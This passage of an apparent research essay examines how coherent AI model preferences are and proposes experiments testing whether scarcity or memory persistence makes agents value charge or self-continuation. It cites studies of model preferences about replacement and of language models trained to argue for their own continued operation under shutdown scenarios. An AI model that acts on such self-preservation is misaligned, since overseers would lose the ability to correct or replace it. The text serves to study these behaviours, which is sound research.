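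A model that chose at random between pairs of outcomes would be unlikely to choose coherently if there were many outcomes. Five outcomes make ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of choice, of which only 120 fit a consistent ranking, so random choices would produce one about 12 per cent of the time. Coherent choices are therefore good evidence of some underlying structure.

That structure could be a set of goals, but it could also be a consistent character or a summary of common opinions in the training text. As with the representation theorems, a utility function can fit an agent's choices without existing inside the agent. The researchers also prompt every choice, so the method can't show that a model would pursue the preferred outcomes without being asked. An increase in coherence with capability suggests that training matters, but doesn't show which pressure is responsible.

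If a utility function belongs to the model, its ranking should stay the same when researchers ask the question differently. They could reverse the order of the options, ask for ratings instead of choices, or let the model act on its preference. In the role-swapping experiment, a demanding test of this kind, many models changed their answer when only their assigned role changed. Those models may still have stable preferences about other things, but their preferences about replacement depended heavily on the framing.

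### The missing experiment

These studies changed what earned reward, what text the models learned from, or what situation they faced after training. To find out whether a constraint can form a goal, researchers would need to vary the constraint during training, keep the reward fixed, and test for the goal in a different setting.

A robot trained where charge is scarce might come to value a full battery for its own sake. To test this, researchers could train two groups of agents from the same starting parameters, with a reward of 1 for each parcel they deliver. In one group, an empty battery ends the episode. In the other, the agents see the same battery gauge and charging points, but an empty battery has no effect. Training continues until both groups deliver equally well. Both groups then face a new task in which charge is useless, and the researchers measure how much reward each agent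 gives up to charge its battery.

If only the agents from the scarce world keep charging, scarcity has changed what they pursue. To rule out habit and mistaken expectations, the researchers should test the agents in a different building with different controls, and use a probe to check that they predict no harm from an empty battery. If an agent predicts no harm and still finds a new route to the charger, that would be much better evidence of a goal.

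A similar experiment could test persistence. Two groups of agents would have the same tasks and reward, but only one would keep its memory between episodes. Researchers would then test whether the agents that kept their memory sacrifice reward in an unrelated task to protect a memory that no longer helps them.

In both experiments, however, the constraint can act through reward, because a charged battery or a useful memory helps an agent earn more reward. Under the behavioural selection model, selecting among agents with equal rewards should separate the constraint's effect from that of reward. Researchers could train 100 agents to the same score, run them without further reward, and repeatedly copy those still running after a fixed time, with small random changes to their parameters. In a comparison group, they would copy the same number of agents, picked at random. Choosing agents for a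 particular trait instead would in effect add a second objective.

Small networks trained from scratch would be a better place to start than language models, which have already learned so much about survival from text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained language models to argue for their own continued operation in single replies, then tested them in 36 longer scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats. In later work on language models, a model trained this way could serve as a positive control. If the scenarios reveal self-preservation in that model but not in one trained under scarcity, the test is sensitive enough for the negative result to count as evidence.
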